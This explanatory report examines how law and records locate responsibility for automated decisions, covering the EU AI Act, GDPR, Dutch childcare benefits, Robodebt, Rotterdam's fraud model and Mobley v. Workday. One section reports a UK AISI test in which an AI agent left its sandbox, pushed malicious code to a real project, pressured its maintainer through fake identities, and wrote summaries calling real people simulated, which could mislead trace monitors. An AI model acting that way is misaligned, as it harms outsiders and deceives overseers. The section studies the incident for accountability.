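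Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank that used a score might have to tell the applicant that the score meant refusal unless an officer overrode it, and that credit history and recent inquiries counted most. The article doesn't mention formulas, weights or counterfactuals, and no court has yet settled how much detail it requires. It doesn't apply where other EU law already gives a person the same right, as the GDPR did for CK.

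Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how a system operated and notice risks. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These articles don't require anyone to store an explanation or to give the affected person access to the logs.

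This division could cause trouble for a bank that rents a language model. The bank owes the applicant an explanation, but part of the record may be on the provider's servers, and the provider may show the bank only a summary of the model's reasoning. The Act requires providers to give deployers instructions for interpreting a system's output, but those instructions are not a full record of an individual decision.

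Six months is also short for a legal dispute. A court ruled in CK's case in October 2019, but the Court of Justice didn't answer the Vienna judges' questions until February 2025. US lenders must keep a consumer's application, and the stated reasons for the decision, for 25 months.

None of the logging duties applies yet. The European Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, and the EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which cover high-risk systems, will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the whole Act is expected to take effect in 2028.

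Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone in the same way, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections. Applicants therefore probably can't make much use of the right before December 2027.

| Law | Who must explain | What the affected person gets | What a court or regulator can get |
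|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | the organisation that makes the automated decision, or the scoring company if others rely heavily on its score | the procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language | the full information, including alleged trade secrets |
| US credit law | the lender, even with another company's model | specific main reasons | the stored application and reasons |
| AI Act | the deployer | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | technical documentation and logs, and sometimes source code |
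| US due process, as in Houston | the public employer | enough detail to show an error | what the parties obtain during the lawsuit |

### Exceptions for fraud and policing

The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Under Article 86, a bank would have to explain refusing a loan because of a credit score, but not blocking a card because a fraud model flagged a payment. The list's entry on public benefits has no such exception, so a new system like SyRI might be covered if officials used it to decide whether to stop or reclaim benefits. Police systems are also on the list, but Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU or national law makes an exception. The Act also puts police and border systems in a non-public part of the EU's register.

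Under the GDPR, lawmakers can restrict the right to an explanation for purposes that include investigating crime and protecting tax or social security. The restriction must be in legislation, so an organisation can't create one for itself, and it must be necessary and proportionate. The legislation must also include safeguards against abuse and, where relevant, give people the right to be told about the restriction unless that would defeat its purpose. Police work comes under a separate EU directive, which has its own grounds for withholding information. SyRI had a basis in legislation and a legitimate purpose, but the court found its safeguards too weak.

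### What judges see and applicants don't

Confidential review addresses both arguments for secrecy. A judge who reads Dun & Bradstreet's formula won't use it to compete with the company, and a judge who reads a list of fraud indicators won't use it to avoid detection. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential even after they leave the job. Under the AI Act, regulators can obtain documentation and logs. They can demand source code only if they need it to check whether a system complies and other methods have proved insufficient. Their task is to check the system, so they don't decide whether a particular applicant should have got a loan.

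Review works only if the organisation hands over the material. The Dutch state gave its judges no more insight into the indicators than it gave the public, so they could not review them. In Houston, the union's expert had partial access, but not enough to reproduce a single score. The ruling in CK's case is stronger on this point because it requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the authority or court.

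A judge who has the full formula may still need help understanding it, as the Vienna court did when it appointed an expert. CK, the applicant, might recognise an old address or a wrong date of birth that no judge or expert would notice. She has a separate right to see and correct her personal data, but without the formula she can't tell which error affected the decision.

In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court limit who sees the confidential documents, but the group must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The Court of Justice quoted this rule without extending it to requests for explanations. If national courts adopted a similar rule, CK and her lawyer could question the company about its formula without other credit bureaus seeing it.

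## Case reports: how records located responsibility

A public inquiry is a better way to see which records help after something has gone badly wrong than a refusal letter or the evidence that two sides bring to court. An inquiry can demand emails and draft legal advice and question the people who wrote them.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that had proved correct with ones that had not. It gave points for several dozen risk factors and added them up, much as SyRI did. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent.

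The civil servant got no information about why an application had scored high. Amnesty takes this finding from a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, which had investigated how the tax authority used data on nationality. A regulator's investigation is good evidence of what the system displayed, but it can't show how often seeing a reason would have changed a civil servant's mind.

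One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. A civil servant who investigated one of these parents could not know that nationality had helped to get the file selected. The civil servant was in the same position as Herbert, the manager in the hiring example. The government told Amnesty that the model did not process data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty replied that it had never claimed otherwise, and that scoring people by citizenship still amounted to racial profiling.

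Parents learned even less than the civil servants. The tax authority suspended their benefits and asked for more evidence, but consistently refused to tell them what was missing or wrong. A missing signature could be enough for an accusation of fraud. If an accused parent had to repay more than €3,000, officials recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without investigating the parent's state of mind. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments.

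The parents were therefore the first to be blamed. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that they had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and by June 2021 about 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, which was a real consequence but a collective one. The title of an article on the affair by the journalist Jesse Frederik translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators", which describes the problem of many hands.

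An explanation on the civil servant's screen might have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, if nationality ranked high enough to appear. It would not have changed the €3,000 threshold, which people had chosen as policy, or revealed that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them. Amnesty itself says that the model doesn't account for all the harm.

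The model also kept learning from new cases, so its decision rule could change without anyone rewriting it. Replaying a disputed decision would have required the version in use when the decision was made. Amnesty wants governments to ban such self-learning systems for decisions that affect people's rights. Freezing the model between approved updates and archiving each version would solve the replay problem, but not address Amnesty's other objections.

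### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that can be explained in one sentence. The welfare agency averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while on benefits. Their tax record correctly showed an annual income of 13 × 1,200 = A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight. The system counted that A$600 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$7,800 in all, and produced a debt the person did not owe.

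Before Robodebt, staff would often have checked such a discrepancy with the employer. Under the scheme, the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, criticised the early letters as unclear. By then the scheme had grown from a limited trial to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

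The central findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* adds that the coded rules then stayed in force until a person changed them. The commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to pass on their concerns, which suggests that earlier warnings had not been passed on far.

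A clear explanation would have helped many recipients, because anyone who had worked for only part of the year could have seen at once that averaging was wrong for them. But the scheme's main defect was that it had no legal basis, and an explanation of a single debt couldn't have revealed that officials had known this. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission found that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law.

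The evidence came from ordinary office records. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might require new legislation, yet the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 stated that none was needed. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who presented it, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaged debts were unlawful, and officials left that advice in draft.

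To reach these findings, the commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It put its recommendations to refer individuals for civil and criminal proceedings in a sealed chapter, so the public could read what had gone wrong before learning who might face charges. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

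Other bodies had chances to stop the scheme much earlier. Part of the Royal Commission's report covers checks that "did not or could not" work, including government lawyers, the Ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some tribunal members ruled against averaged debts from 2017 onwards. The tribunal didn't publish these first-instance decisions and the department didn't appeal, so each ruling helped one person but didn't change the scheme. The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions and that the department bring them to its senior officials' attention.

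### Rotterdam's fraud model

The Rotterdam case shows what outsiders can do once they have the model itself. The city used a scoring model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and those selected had no way of learning why. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

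The city later disclosed the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired*, who published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' opinions of people, and combined 500 decision trees. The journalists invented welfare recipients, changed one characteristic at a time and checked how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise it.

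They needed no explanations for this, because they could run as many test cases as they liked. Disclosure was also less risky than it would be for a current model, because nobody could profit from gaming one that the city had retired.

The tests showed what the model did, but they could not show who had decided to include a caseworker's opinion of someone in a fraud score. The consulting firm Accenture had built an early version and city staff had developed it further, so even identifying which organisation chose a given input requires development records that the model file doesn't contain.

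### Vendor or user: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California.

Workday argued that it only supplies tools and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed most of the case to continue because Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software went beyond applying employers' criteria and took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

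Mobley had no explanation for any of his rejections, but one was timestamped 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing made it plausible that no person had read the application, although it couldn't show which characteristic had counted against him.

In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim against Workday proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. This preliminary ruling was not a finding that the software discriminates. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to identify customers that had turned on certain AI features. If Workday and an employer each say the other made the decision, a record of who turned on which AI feature will probably be more useful than any feature attribution.

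### Who reads explanations inside firms

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most of the explanations described in the interviews went to the engineers who had built the model, and they used them to find faults in it. Few reached the people whose cases the model decided.

An explanation made for debugging tends to contain what an engineer needs, such as which input behaves strangely. There is no reason to include the name of the manager who approved the model, because the engineer already knows it or doesn't need to. If a firm later stores these explanations as its record of decisions, the record will describe inputs in detail but contain very little about approvals.

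One physician feared liability for documenting a response to AI advice. If many professionals share that fear, records will be least complete where a person accepts or overrides the machine, which is where investigators most need them. People with something to hide are also unlikely to volunteer it in research interviews.

### An AI agent that attacked a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left that network, submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

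AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nine of the ten runs were with Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The companies' first statements focused on the test. OpenAI told Scientific American that its conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing such tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later accepted that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed. By October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) was accusing the model of "severe overreach and dishonesty".

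#### What the transcripts and replays established

An agent's transcript contains each action and reply, along with the reasoning trace, so it is a much fuller explanation record than any lender keeps. The transcript established what Mythos 5 had done. But in it the model called the people it targeted "personas" and wrote that they were simulated parts of the exercise. On that evidence alone, an investigator might have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake.

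Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that conclusion by repeatedly resuming the transcript from just before the malicious submission. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 facts to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and then let the model continue. Another AI system simulated the replies to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

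With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model attacked in circumstances where it could give the right answer, so a simple mistake about the facts can't explain the conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many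 human developers keep one. In 17%, it argued in a circle that the target couldn't be an outsider because a proper exercise would never target one.

These figures come from the model's answers to questions, though a preliminary look at its reasoning traces found similar arguments. Depending on the model, the traces contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack.

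The model's summaries were unreliable records because they used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. The researchers had to correct this before they could run the replays. An organisation that had saved only the summaries to reduce storage would have had no evidence that the model's description was false.

The same flaw can cause a monitor that reads reasoning traces to miss an attack. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the trace described the attack as legitimate.

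The replays used simulated environments, and the researchers had no independent way to verify whether a trace or an answer was accurate. The replays also can't show why newer models behave better. In 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

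#### What only the set-up could explain

In its October post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) examines how the model's failure to respect limits contributed to the incident, but says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Most of the reasons this one did not were missing from the model's reasoning and had to come from the people who had designed and run the test.

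AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour. In some runs the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, though the agent also misbehaved in runs without this fault. The instructions did not forbid using the open internet or deceiving people. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the runs as they happened, so the behaviour, which began on 25 July, went unnoticed until a general security alert on 28 July. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement "quickly enough" as models became more capable.

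In one of the replays, researchers compared runs with and without the missing instruction, an explicit prohibition. When given 16 added facts, Mythos 5 continued in all the runs without the prohibition and in only 12% of the runs with it. This suggests that an explicit limit would have prevented many such attacks, so the people who wrote the instructions share responsibility with those who trained the model. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers put the prohibition in the summary, whereas a tester would normally put it in the original instructions.

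The test's set-up also affects how to read the trace. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because of a misconfiguration. In those tests, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so a model that wrote "this is only a simulation" was repeating what it had been told. At AISI, Mythos 5 had reached that conclusion itself, through poor reasoning. The two traces could contain the same sentence, and an investigator would need the test's configuration to know how much blame the model's developer deserves.

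AISI and Anthropic were both investigating themselves, which is a reason for caution. AISI would look better if the model were at fault, and Anthropic would look better if the test were. But AISI published its own misjudgements and Anthropic condemned its own model's conduct, and such admissions are more credible than excuses. They also shared unredacted transcripts, and AISI is giving METR, an independent evaluator, access for a review. AISI uses "we" when describing the decision to leave the internet open, which is enough to hold the institution responsible but not to judge any individual's part in the decision.

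### Missing explanations and missing names

| Case | Who got the blame first | What an explanation of the output could have exposed | What it could not have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | parents | the use of nationality | the repayment policy and the pressure to recover money |
| Robodebt | benefit recipients | that averaging was wrong for people with uneven incomes | the ignored legal advice |
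| Rotterdam | the recipients under investigation | some of the inputs that raised a score | who chose those inputs |
| AISI test | the test conditions, according to the companies | little, since the model's reasoning was available and misleading | who left the internet open, and why |

The Dutch case comes closest to being purely a failure to explain. If the tax authority had told parents which document was missing, many could have supplied it and kept their benefits. People who received Robodebt letters also needed an explanation, but the scheme was unlawful, and better letters alone would have left it running, perhaps with fewer complaints to draw attention to it.

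The royal commission's recommendations fit this diagnosis. Two of the 57 would require plain-language explanations of how processes work, and one of those would also open business rules and algorithms to independent experts. At least a dozen concern what officials must write down or pass on. For example, a proposal to cabinet would have to include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. Officials who receive draft legal advice would have three months to have it finalised or to document their decision to leave it in draft, with reasons. Departments would have to record the assumptions behind their savings estimates and the sources of their data.

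Almost none of this would help anyone game a welfare system or copy a model, and governments keep such papers secret for other reasons. The commission therefore also wanted Australia to stop keeping documents confidential just because they are labelled "Cabinet document", and to require an identifiable public-interest reason in each case.
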